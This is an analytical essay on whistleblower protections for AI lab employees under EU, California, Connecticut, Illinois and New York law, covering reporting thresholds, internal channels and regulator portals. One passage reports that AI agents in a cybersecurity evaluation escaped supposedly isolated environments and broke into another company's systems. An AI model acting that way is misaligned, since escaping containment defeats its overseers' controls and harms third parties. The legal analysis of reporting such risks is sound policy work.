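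Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the European rules would protect workers who report risks that arise solely from internal deployment, where only a developer's employees use the model. SB 53 is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to manage those risks and summarise them for the state.

### Duties that have not begun

An employee might find today that a recruitment tool lacks the risk controls that the omnibus postponed to December 2027. She might argue that a future breach is "very likely to occur" if, for example, internal emails show that the company plans to launch a non-compliant tool in January 2028. That argument is weaker now than it will be nearer the date, because a company with fourteen months left can easily change its plans. Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly.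 She would do better to rely on a law that already applies, such as data protection law.

A worker who is honestly mistaken about the date may still be protected, because she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information fell within the Directive's scope. If she reported a missing control in August 2026, relying on official guidance that gave the original date, she could argue that she had such grounds. That argument will weaken as news of the delay spreads.

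For frontier staff, the relevant date in Article 111 is 2 August 2027, the compliance deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Failing to evaluate a new model may already be a breach, while the same omission for an older model may not be one until that deadline.

### How sure must the reporter be?

All of these laws can protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, but they word the required belief differently. The Directive requires reasonable grounds to believe. SB 53, section 1102.5 and Connecticut's frontier section require reasonable cause to believe. Section 740 protects an employee who "reasonably believes" there is a violation or danger, and the Illinois Whistleblower Act requires only a good-faith belief.

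The versions that use the word "reasonable" probably differ little in practice. Each requires facts that would lead a sensible person in the reporter's position to the same conclusion. Section 740 does not define the term, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that at least one New York court, interpreting the similar law for public employees, looked for a "good faith, reasonable basis". Employers do contest this requirement, as in the New York state case *Cueto v. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), where the defendant argued that its former employee could not establish a reasonable belief that it had broken the law.

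Good faith is easier to show because it depends on the worker's honesty, not the strength of her evidence. SB 53 uses this lower standard only for access to a large developer's anonymous internal reporting process.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who gave free legal advice to signatories of the 2024 open letter, also wanted good faith to be the standard for protection. He worried that uncertainty about what the law covers would keep employees from coming forward. An engineer knows whether she sincerely believes a model is dangerous, but is less able to judge whether a court would find her grounds reasonable. Lessig thought a technical worker should not have to act as a lawyer or risk analyst before speaking.

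LawAI's analysis of SB 53 offers a reply to Lessig, though it wasn't written as one. LawAI considers the "reasonable cause" standard friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. The employee doesn't have to prove that the danger exists, and a specialist who has seen the test results will usually have good grounds for her concern. The standard also excludes warnings that are sincere but baseless.

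Some critics want weak claims filtered out more strictly. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written before the bill passed, argued that an employee facing dismissal could delay it for months by filing a weak claim. The essay was criticizing the "reasonable cause" a court needs to order temporary relief, which is a separate test from the employee's own belief. But a good-faith standard for protection would presumably worry the same critics more.

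Luskin overstates the difference in describing SB 53's demand for more than good faith as a departure from standard whistleblower law. Section 1102.5, section 740 and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act all require a reasonable belief. SB 53 is unusual in what the employee must believe. In New York, an employee needs reasonable grounds to think that people are in danger. In California, if no law has been broken, she needs reasonable grounds to think that a single incident of a listed kind could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses.

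Lessig is therefore right that California's rule will deter people, but lowering the standard of belief would address only part of the problem. An employee who honestly thinks that 40 people could die would still be unprotected under a good-faith test, because 40 deaths is below the act's threshold for a catastrophe. Removing the casualty threshold would help her more. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, written about an earlier draft, asked for employees who report in good faith to be protected even if the risk later proved to be below the threshold. The signed law already does this in part by protecting an employee whose estimate was reasonable when she made it.

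### Five reports under each law

The table applies these rules to a safety researcher at a large developer who reports to a public authority in January 2027. She has reasonable grounds for what she says, has taken any steps the law requires first, and works where the law applies.

| What she reports | EU: the Directive | California: SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Connecticut: SB 5 and section 31-51m | Illinois: SB 315 and Whistleblower Act | New York: section 740 |
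|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false public claim about catastrophic risk | Probably protected | Protected | Unsettled | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| A risk of 40 deaths | Probably protected, if the company has not mitigated it | Only if the company also broke a law | Doubtful | Protected | Protected |
| An injury after loss of control, not reported to the authorities | Protected, if it is a "serious incident" | Protected once the deadline has passed | Doubtful | Protected | Protected |
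| A risk of a large cyberattack directed by a user | Probably protected | Unsettled | Unsettled | Protected if it endangers health or safety | Protected if it endangers health or safety |
| Agents that enter another company's systems during a test | Unsettled | Probably protected | Unsettled | Probably protected | Unsettled |

**A false public safety claim.** The company announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, although its own tests showed that it could. California's ban on false statements covers this directly. The company could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but the researcher needs only reasonable cause to believe that the executives broke the law, even if she does not know what they were thinking. A test report they received before the announcement should be enough.

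The AI Act has no equivalent general ban on false public statements. In the EU she could report a breach of consumer law if the claim misled buyers, or report an attempt to conceal a failure to mitigate the risk. In New York, the claim would probably breach the RAISE Act if it appeared in a document the act requires, and she could report the underlying danger either way. She could make the same two arguments under Illinois's general law. In Connecticut she would have to find a consumer law that the statement violated, or show that it concealed a catastrophic danger.

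If the claim were instead that a chatbot is safe for children, SB 53 would not cover it, because the danger is not catastrophic. A California employee could still use section 1102.5 if the claim broke a consumer protection law.

**A risk of 40 deaths.** A model helps users make a toxic gas that could kill about 40 people in a crowded room. The number of deaths makes no difference in New York and Illinois. It could decide the case in California, so the researcher should also estimate serious injuries, since eleven of them would bring the total to 51. If the total stays at 40, she needs a violation, such as the breach of a commitment in the developer's framework to block models with this ability. In Connecticut, she has no framework to rely on.

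The AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a systemic risk, but it does require large-scale effects. A company could argue that one gas attack is too small to qualify. The researcher could answer that a model available across Europe could help many attackers. That argument would be weaker under California's law, which requires the harm to come from a single incident.

Suppose a developer loses control of a model, someone is injured, and the company tells no authority. SB 53 gives the company 15 days to report the incident, or 24 hours in an emergency, when the report goes to an appropriate authority such as the police. The company's failure to report is not a violation until the deadline passes, but the researcher may still be able to report the danger before then.

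In practice, she may find it hard to learn whether the company filed a report, because California exempts these reports from public records requests. She may have to rely on what colleagues tell her. LawAI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed a report, since worried employees may otherwise go to the attorney general unnecessarily.

New York and Illinois will have reporting duties by January. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property or the environment, so companies must report some incidents in Europe that they need not report in California. Connecticut imposes no reporting duty, so the researcher there would have to show that the incident revealed a continuing catastrophic danger or that the failure to report it broke some other law.

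**A large cyberattack directed by a human user.** The researcher learns that the model can help a criminal shut down a region's hospitals. LawAI reads SB 53 as excluding attacks that a human directs, however large. That is the natural reading when the user supervises each step, but the statute refers to human "oversight, intervention, or supervision", not direction. If a user typed one instruction and left the model to run the attack alone for three days, a court could find that nobody meaningfully supervised it. The same uncertainty arises in Connecticut.

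If the attack has happened, the user has committed a crime, and section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation by anyone. It does not protect a warning that the company is leaving the model open to future criminal use, unless doing so also violates the company's framework. New York and Illinois cover that warning if the attack would endanger health or safety, as an attack on hospitals plainly would. An attack that only drained bank accounts would be harder to bring under those laws. In the EU, the duty to mitigate systemic risk contains no exception for attacks that humans direct.

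**Agents that enter another company's systems.** In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. If such an intrusion injures nobody, it could count as a critical safety incident under California's list only if the agents deceived their developer to get around its controls. The list excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test of deception. It is therefore unsettled whether the developer has to report the intrusion to the state.

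A California safety researcher can report the danger that the intrusion revealed without settling that question. The danger is that agents that evade control or attack computers unsupervised could do far more damage next time. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the damage could reach the statutory scale, and a large coordinated break-in is useful evidence. She could also check whether the company kept the containment promises in its framework.

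Her colleague in Connecticut has a harder task, because the act there doesn't list evasion of control, and if the agents only looked at or copied data, they did not carry out a cyberattack as the act defines one. She would have to argue that the next intrusion could be a theft or a more destructive attack. A worker in New York or Illinois could report a specific danger to the public, or a computer crime. The danger might be hard to specify after an intrusion that hurt nobody, and most computer crimes require intent, which a developer surprised by its own agents may not have had. The worker would be somewhat safer in Illinois, where good faith is enough.

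In the EU, whether the report is protected may depend on whether the model was already on the market. The AI Act does not apply to testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The developer would say that it had planned a closed test and never meant the agents to leave it, while the researcher would say that the test became a real-world one when the agents entered another company's systems. If the agents also obtained personal data, she could avoid this dispute by reporting a breach of data protection law.

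## What must a company's own reporting process provide?

An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a model will usually tell someone at work before reporting it to an official. In the SEC's whistleblower programme, three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to deal with the problem inside their organisation, according to AIWI's campaign post *Call on AI companies*. Because all of them eventually went to the SEC, the figure doesn't measure how often internal reporting works. When it does work, it is probably quick, because colleagues who already understand the model can repair a safeguard or postpone a launch within days, while an outside authority would first have to learn what the model does.

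### California's anonymous channel

SB 53 protects safety staff even if they report only to a manager or to a colleague on the safety staff who has authority to investigate. It also requires large frontier developers to run a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Under FindLaw's text of section 1107.1, safety staff can use this process to report on both subjects SB 53 covers, catastrophic dangers and violations of the act.

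Only larger frontier developers must open an anonymous reporting channel, though some summaries wrongly extend this duty to every frontier developer. Smaller developers must still tell safety staff their rights.

The company must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response to the report. The statute makes no exception for slow investigations, so a company that has done nothing for a month must tell the reporter that.

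The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. LawAI considers this the most important feature of the process because it lets the board oversee the reporting channel as well as hear the complaints. For example, a director who sees the same unresolved report in March and June can ask who is responsible for the delay.

If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. However, this exception does not forbid the company from sharing it, and does not specify who investigates. A company could therefore hand the report to the research manager accused in it, although a court might well decide that such a process was not reasonable.

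SB 53's notice duty applies to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, but it only requires them to inform safety staff. Other employees have to rely on the general whistleblower notice that California's Labor Code requires every employer to display, and they can't learn from it whether their company lets them use the anonymous channel.

### Connecticut, Illinois and New York

In Connecticut, the notice duty began on 1 October 2026, three months before large developers must open their channels. Those channels need only accept reports of catastrophic danger. Updates must be "reasonable", so a company could defend sending one every two months. But Connecticut improved on California's rule about accused executives by prohibiting the company from sharing the report, or any update on it, with an officer or director whom the report accuses. Davis Polk reads the law the same way.

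The process and notice rules in Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* take effect on 1 January 2027 and follow California's almost word for word, including the weaker rule on accused executives. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the duty to publish a safety framework begins a year later, so staff will have fewer violations to report in 2027.

New York requires companies only to post a notice of employees' rights under section 740. They do not need to have a reporting process, even though workers must normally try to notify their employer first. A developer with an anonymous hotline in San Francisco will probably let its New York staff use it, but they have no legal right to it.

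| Law | Who must run a process | What it must accept | Anonymous reports | Replies to the reporter | Reports to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic dangers; violations of the act | Yes | Monthly | Quarterly |
| SB 5 (Connecticut) | Large frontier developers, by 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic dangers | Yes | "Reasonable" updates | Quarterly |
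| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers, from 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic dangers; violations of the act | Yes | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Section 740 (New York) | Nobody | – | – | – | – |
| The Directive | Private companies with 50 or more workers | Breaches | National law decides | Acknowledgement within seven days; feedback within three months | Not required |

### The European process

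Articles 8 and 9 of the Directive (EU consolidated text) require every private company with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, regardless of its revenue or computing power. A 60-person company in Paris that evaluates other companies' models needs a channel, although no American state would require one. But the threshold applies to each legal entity, so an American developer whose Irish subsidiary employs 20 people may have no duty there.

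The company must acknowledge a report within seven days. It must appoint an impartial person or department to follow up diligently, and keep the reporter's identity from unauthorised staff. It must also give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If the company never acknowledges the report, the three months start when the seven days run out.

The Directive defines feedback as information about the action the company has taken or plans to take, and the grounds for it. A European company that decides to do nothing therefore has to explain why, whereas a Californian company can report that it has closed the investigation and taken no action, without giving reasons.

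The Directive requires no further feedback after that. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, Irish law requires the company to give further feedback every three months until it closes the case, if the reporter asks for it in writing.

A company must open its internal reporting channel to its own workers and may also open it to contractors, shareholders and former staff. The Directive protects a contractor who tests models if she reports through the channel, but it does not entitle her to use it.

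The Directive's main gap here is anonymous reporting. Article 6 lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, and Article 9 requires companies to follow up on them only where national law does. The Directive still protects people who report anonymously if their employer later identifies them and they meet the usual conditions.

### What the EU's code of practice adds

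Most of the large developers that operate in Europe have made further commitments by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

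The Safety and Security chapter contains the passage on whistleblowers. In Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The measure gives seven examples of what would indicate one, and four of them bear on reporting:

- anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know the channels for doing so;
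- staff actively use the internal channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately;
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find, for instance by publishing it;
- the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The code gives these as examples, joined by "and/or". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also presents the yearly notice as one way a provider might foster a good culture. A signatory that keeps its whistleblower policy secret has therefore not clearly broken the code, though it might have to show the AI Office other signs of a healthy culture. Measure 8.1 of the same chapter is much firmer, since it lists conditions and presumes that a signatory who meets all of them has complied.

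The passage still goes beyond the Directive in useful ways. Its yearly notice would go to all workers, while California's goes only to safety staff. Its promise not to retaliate covers reports about systemic risks even when no breach is involved, which the Directive leaves out. But a company makes this promise to show regulators that it complies with the AI Act, and a worker who loses her job would struggle to enforce it in court.

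### One report in California and in Europe

Suppose that on Monday 4 January 2027 a safety researcher in San Francisco learns that her company has dropped a weapons evaluation it promised in its framework. The model is due for release in three weeks. A colleague at the company's European subsidiary, which has 80 workers, has the same evidence. Both report this anonymously that day.

**Week 1.** California sets no deadline for acknowledging a report. The European company must acknowledge the report by 11 January if national law requires it to handle anonymous reports. Otherwise, the colleague may hear nothing and will have to decide whether to give his name and rely on the company's duty of confidentiality.

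The model goes on sale on 25 January, in week 4. By then, the San Francisco researcher is not entitled to have received any message, and her colleague is entitled only to an acknowledgement that the report was received. The European company should have begun a diligent follow-up, but neither process requires a company to delay a release while it investigates.

**In weeks 5 to 13**, the researcher's first three monthly updates are due by about 4 February, by about 4 March and in early April. By the end of March, the officers and directors must have seen her report and the company's response, unless she accused one of them. Her colleague has no right to any updates during this period.

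If the company acknowledged his report on the last permitted day, it must give him feedback, with reasons, by 11 April, in week 14. The researcher's updates continue.

California's rules are better at keeping a slow case from being dropped, while the EU's are better at obtaining an explanation. Both timetables are too slow for a company that can go from a final test to a public launch in three weeks. Someone with an urgent warning should treat the deadlines as the slowest acceptable response and get advice about going to an authority well before they expire.

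### Can staff trust the channel?

An anonymous report is easier to trace if only safety staff may use the channel. LawAI thinks that California law already protects any employee who uses the channel to report a violation, but that it is unclear whether companies will open it to everyone. They should, since doing so would be little burden. The quarterly reports also make anonymous reporters easier to identify, because they show the text of a disclosure to a dozen or more senior people, some of whom may recognise the phrasing or know who attended a particular meeting.

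Being identified matters more because, as LawAI points out, good faith is enough to use the channel but not enough to be protected from retaliation. A junior researcher who sincerely misreads a test result could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and her job, and have no claim under the act. The legislature could fix this by protecting everyone who uses the channel in good faith.

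Another problem is that the act doesn't define "reasonable." LawAI worries that a company could have the process run by its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. Before OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized the company for routing reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI if the whistleblower sued.

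It can help to involve lawyers, who know which incidents the company must report to the state and how soon, but they shouldn't control whether a report reaches the board. The Directive's requirement of an impartial handler is better on this point, though it is less strict than it sounds, because recital 56 lists a legal officer among the people who could do the job at a smaller company. Article 8 also allows an outside firm to operate the channel. SB 53 doesn't prevent a Californian developer from using one too, and an outside operator could pass on the facts without revealing the reporter's name.

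LawAI's case for internal channels is that anonymity encourages people to report inside the company, which can then solve the problem quickly without involving anyone else. The argument is persuasive for mistakes. If an engineer discovers that a safety filter has silently stopped working, her managers will probably be glad to know. The argument is much less persuasive when managers have chosen the risk, for example by overruling the safety team to meet a launch date, because they learn nothing new from an employee's report. In those cases the useful part of SB 53 is the quarterly report, from which outside directors may first learn of the decision.

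Depending on the kind of risk, 66% to 75% of the experts surveyed in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) agreed that whistleblower protections would effectively reduce it. The range for sharing information about safety incidents was 70% to 91%. The whistleblower question covered policies for reporting safely without retaliation or restrictive agreements, so the survey did not measure the value of an internal hotline separately.

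### What the companies have published

OpenAI has published its whole policy on raising concerns. Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private, according to their survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because it covers only that subject. SB 53 also requires a channel for reporting catastrophic dangers, including those the framework failed to foresee, so Anthropic presumably handles reports of those dangers under unpublished procedures.

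AIWI's *AI Companies*, a comparison of six developers, rates Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as disclosing a minimum but lacking a public whistleblowing policy and reporting system. It gives Anthropic the same rating, which apparently predates the December publication. None of the six publishes outcomes, such as how many reports it received or how it resolved them.

The Information reported that when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company, which the article does not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

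The Future of Life Institute has scored companies' whistleblowing policies on a ten-point scale, using criteria such as whom a policy covers and whether it explains the right to go to outside authorities. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) also scored ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, as a benchmark. The table compares that edition, from July, with the November edition.

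| | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, November 2025 | People covered, November | Ease of access, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 3 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 10 | 0 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 2 | 0 |
| ISO 37002 | 8.35 | – | – | – |

The best companies' scores were little more than half the standard's. The last two columns also show that no company both covered the people around it and let them read the policy. OpenAI's policy was easy to find but covered few people besides its employees. Google's covered nearly everyone on the institute's list, but the contractors and suppliers it covered would have had trouble finding it.

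The rise in scores between July and November doesn't prove that any hotline improved. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic described its unpublished policy in a survey, including whom the policy covers and how it protects confidentiality, so part of Anthropic's higher score may reflect fuller answers. Anthropic received its zero for ease of access before it published the policy in December.

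Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's July 2026 index gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI a failing grade. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The grades cover each company's safety practices as a whole, so they are a poor guide to how it handles a worker's report.

A good written policy also doesn't prove that a company treats whistleblowers well. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes a lawsuit by a former Google Cloud director who alleges that his supervisor blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct. The claim is unproven and unrelated to AI safety, but it concerns a company with one of the highest-scoring policies. The institute found no publicly reported cases of retaliation at OpenAI or Anthropic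 between its summer and November reviews. This is weak evidence of good treatment, because someone who faced retaliation after using an anonymous channel might well settle quietly.

### What workers know and trust

Evidence from workers is limited. Ganz and Koch report that in an AIWI survey of employees at frontier laboratories, every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They give no sample size. People who answer a whistleblower organisation's questions are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of the workforce feels this way.

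The survey question was about government, but the answer also matters for internal channels, because employees who expect nothing from officials can turn only to the company's process or the press. One insider AIWI quotes from its 2025 survey wanted a dedicated channel that people could be sure was "both authorized and appropriate" to use. The comment came up in a discussion of regulators' channels, but a clear yearly notice from an employer could give staff much the same assurance about an internal one.

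AIWI also argues that strong official channels push companies to build safer and more independent internal ones, and says this has happened in both Europe and the United States. The effect is plausible, because a company that knows its staff can easily go to a regulator has a reason to earn their trust first.

Companies could easily collect better evidence. The code of practice already suggests anonymous surveys asking staff whether they know the reporting channels and feel comfortable using them. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published the survey results, along with the number of reports they received and the time they took to answer, employees could judge a channel before they had to rely on it.

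## May a report go to a regulator, to the public or across a border?

An employee who distrusts her company's channel, or has used it and got nowhere, has to report outside the company, but each of these laws protects reports to only some outside bodies. SB 53 protects a safety researcher in San Francisco who warns California's attorney general about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. She probably has no protection if she sends the same warning to New York's attorney general or to a newspaper.

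### The AI Office's inbox

The AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so it is the obvious recipient in Europe for reports of breaches. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can use the office's reporting tool if they have a professional connection to a provider of such models, or to a provider of an AI system that the office supervises. Pingen lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language and attach documents.

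Each reporter gets a secure inbox, where she can follow the case and answer the office's questions without giving her name. An anonymous letter can fail because it leaves out one detail, such as which version of a model a test covered, but officials can use the inbox to ask for that detail.

According to Pingen, the office has set itself limits of seven working days to confirm receipt of a report and 14 working days to tell the reporter whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. If an engineer reported on 4 January 2027 that her company planned to release a model on 25 January without a required evaluation, she would learn whether the office could take the case by about 22 January, the last working day before the release.

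The Directive does not impose these limits, because its deadlines bind "competent authorities", which Article 5 defines as national ones. AIWI says the AI Office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that national authorities must meet, which it calls unprecedented for an EU-level body. Three dedicated staff members receive all the reports, and the office needs the reporter's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. AIWI says it cannot verify how these protections work in practice.

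The tool opened more than ten months ago, but the Commission does not appear to have published any figures on its use. An insider therefore can't tell how many reports the office has received or whether any of them led to an investigation. Even a yearly total would help, without identifying anyone.

The AI Office has two other channels, and a worker who picks the wrong one could reveal her identity without getting her report accepted. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, anyone may use the tool, but complainants must identify themselves and give contact details. The tool excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of general-purpose model providers, so it would not accept an engineer's complaint about a missing model evaluation.

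Companies that build products on another company's model have a channel for reporting breaches of those three articles. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* makes clear that this channel isn't anonymous either. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after it closes the file, and that the accused provider can see the file to defend itself. A start-up that depends on the provider may prefer to keep quiet. One of its engineers could probably use the whistleblower tool instead, since the Directive covers breaches in another organisation that the reporter is in contact with through her work.

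### Brussels or a national authority

Under Article 6(4) of the Directive's consolidated text, people who report to EU institutions, bodies, offices or agencies qualify for protection under the same conditions as people who report externally to a national authority. This provision is needed because the Directive defines external reporting as reporting to a competent authority, and the AI Office is not one.

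Article 10 lets a reporter go directly to an outside authority without first reporting to her employer. Under Article 7, member states need only encourage internal reporting, and only where it could resolve the breach and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. An engineer in Dublin can write to the AI Office on the day she discovers a breach, without telling her manager.

National authorities have firmer duties than the AI Office. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the reporter objects or an acknowledgement would risk revealing her identity. They must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases, and eventually tell her the final outcome. An authority that cannot deal with a report must pass it to one that can and tell the reporter. But each member state decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports.

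Reporting a breach of the rules on general-purpose models to a national authority mostly adds a step before the report reaches the AI Office. It makes more sense when the same conduct also breaks another law. For example, if a company trained its model on stolen medical records, the national data protection authority can investigate that itself.

### Whom the American laws name

FindLaw's text of SB 53 lists four recipients for a covered employee's report: the attorney general, "a federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The last two work inside the company.

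The law does not define "federal authority". LawAI thinks the term is broad but may exclude members of Congress, so a report to a senator might not be protected. A researcher might well think first of Senator Grassley, who publicly took up the complaints about OpenAI in 2024. She would be safer if she also wrote to a federal agency or the attorney general before contacting him.

California's Office of Emergency Services is also missing from the list, although companies must send it their incident reports. An employee who believes that her company concealed an incident can still report it to the office, because section 1102.5 protects reports of violations to any government agency. If she knows only of a danger that breaks no law, she has to tell the attorney general or a federal authority. The attorney general may pass employees' reports on to other state agencies, so the omission probably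 only delays the information.

It is less clear what the attorney general could do with such a report. LawAI points out that the office has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. SB 53's rule on dangers was meant for cases where no law has been broken. The attorney general could still question the company, and the answers might reveal a violation, such as a broken commitment in its safety framework. If they didn't, the worker would be protected for making the report, but nobody would have clear power to act on it.

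Covered employees may also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which serves workers in every industry. The office refers calls to whichever authority should review them. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. LawAI's criticism that California's outside channels have no confidentiality requirements is therefore slightly overstated for the hotline, though it holds for what happens after that review.

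From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' disclosures. The first report should give Californians official data on how often insiders use the law, which the Commission has not given Europeans. It will cover only disclosures by safety staff, so it will leave out a product engineer's report of a violation under section 1102.5.

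Davis Wright Tremaine notes that safety staff in Illinois may use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The hotline mostly handles matters such as unpaid wages, so a caller with concerns about a model's knowledge of pathogens may need to explain the issue in more detail. The state's Whistleblower Act also protects reports to government agencies generally. In Connecticut, the attorney general enforces the frontier rules and is the natural person to tell about a catastrophic danger. Section 31-51m also protects reports of violations to state and federal agencies.

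None of these three states makes an employee try her employer before she contacts the authorities.

### New York's employer-first rule

New York has the longest list of recipients. Section 740, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects disclosures to any "public body". The term includes Congress, state legislatures and elected local bodies, and their members and employees. It also includes courts, grand juries, regulators, prosecutors, police and executive departments at every level of government. A New Yorker who writes to a senator or a city council member therefore avoids the doubt under SB 53.

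In return, she must first make a good-faith effort to bring the problem to a supervisor and allow a reasonable opportunity to correct it. The duty falls away in five situations:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment;
- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor;
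- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to her or someone else;
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, thinks these exceptions make the duty superfluous. The last exception will often apply in the AI industry, because managers who overrule their safety team already know about the danger.

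The exception for imminent danger requires the danger to be both imminent and serious, although Fisher Phillips describes it as covering either. A grave flaw in a model six months from release might not qualify. The exception also applies only where the danger exists, and does not mention what the employee reasonably believed. Someone who bypasses her supervisor because of a danger that turns out not to exist could lose her protection, even though section 740 would have protected her despite the same mistake if she had told the supervisor first.

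So the duty still matters, mainly to an engineer who has found something her managers don't know about. She should email them about it, which will prove that she tried to tell them. The statute doesn't define a reasonable opportunity to correct, so if the release is three weeks away, she would be wise to give a date by which she expects an answer.

The employer-first rule sensibly gives a company the chance to repair an honest mistake, and spares officials from investigating faults that an engineer could quickly fix. But most recipients of SEC awards reported internally first, although the SEC's programme doesn't require it. A legal duty therefore mostly affects people who had some reason to avoid their managers, and not every such reason fits one of the five exceptions. The duty also undermines anonymity. If a researcher emails her supervisor about a test and the attorney general receives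 an unsigned tip about the same test a month later, the company can easily guess who sent it.

### The appeal of 17 September 2026

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, appealed to AI workers on 17 September for information about dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in the development of AI, as Gurrieri (2026) reported in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*. The appeal names no company or investigation and directs people to a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI* quoted James as saying that the promise of AI was "no excuse for using this technology to break the law".

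The portal launched in October 2019, as Maimin and McGee (2019) described in *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*. Only the invitation to one industry is new, though some coverage, including Our Town Downtown's, gives the impression that James had just opened the portal.

James can already enforce some laws against AI companies. A legal briefing on Mondaq lists the SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which her office can bring civil claims over hacking. She will also enforce the RAISE Act from January. Until then, a report of badly protected customer data gives her stronger legal grounds to act than a report that a company has no safety framework.

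The appeal encourages workers to write straight to the attorney general, but section 740 normally requires them to try to tell a supervisor first. If a worker followed the appeal and her employer later identified her, she might have no claim. James's office could prevent this by printing the requirement and its five exceptions next to the complaint form.

The Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reports that the New York City Council is considering a proposal to let whistleblowers receive part of the fines from AI companies that break the law.

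### When a worker may go to the press

The Directive is the only law in this comparison with express rules on public disclosure. Article 15, which makes up the chapter headed *Public disclosures*, offers two ways to qualify. A worker may go public if she first reported to an outside authority, with or without an internal report beforehand, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit. She may also go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

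- the breach may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage;
- a report to the authorities would carry a risk of retaliation, or has little prospect of success because of the particular circumstances, for instance because an authority is colluding with the company.

The mention of irreversible damage applies particularly well to publishing a model's weights, because a company can't recall them once people have downloaded them. Suppose an engineer in Paris knows that her company will publish a model's weights on Friday without having evaluated whether the model can help with weapons. She has a good argument for calling a journalist on Wednesday. Her argument would be weaker if the company offered the model only through its own servers, where it could switch the model off.

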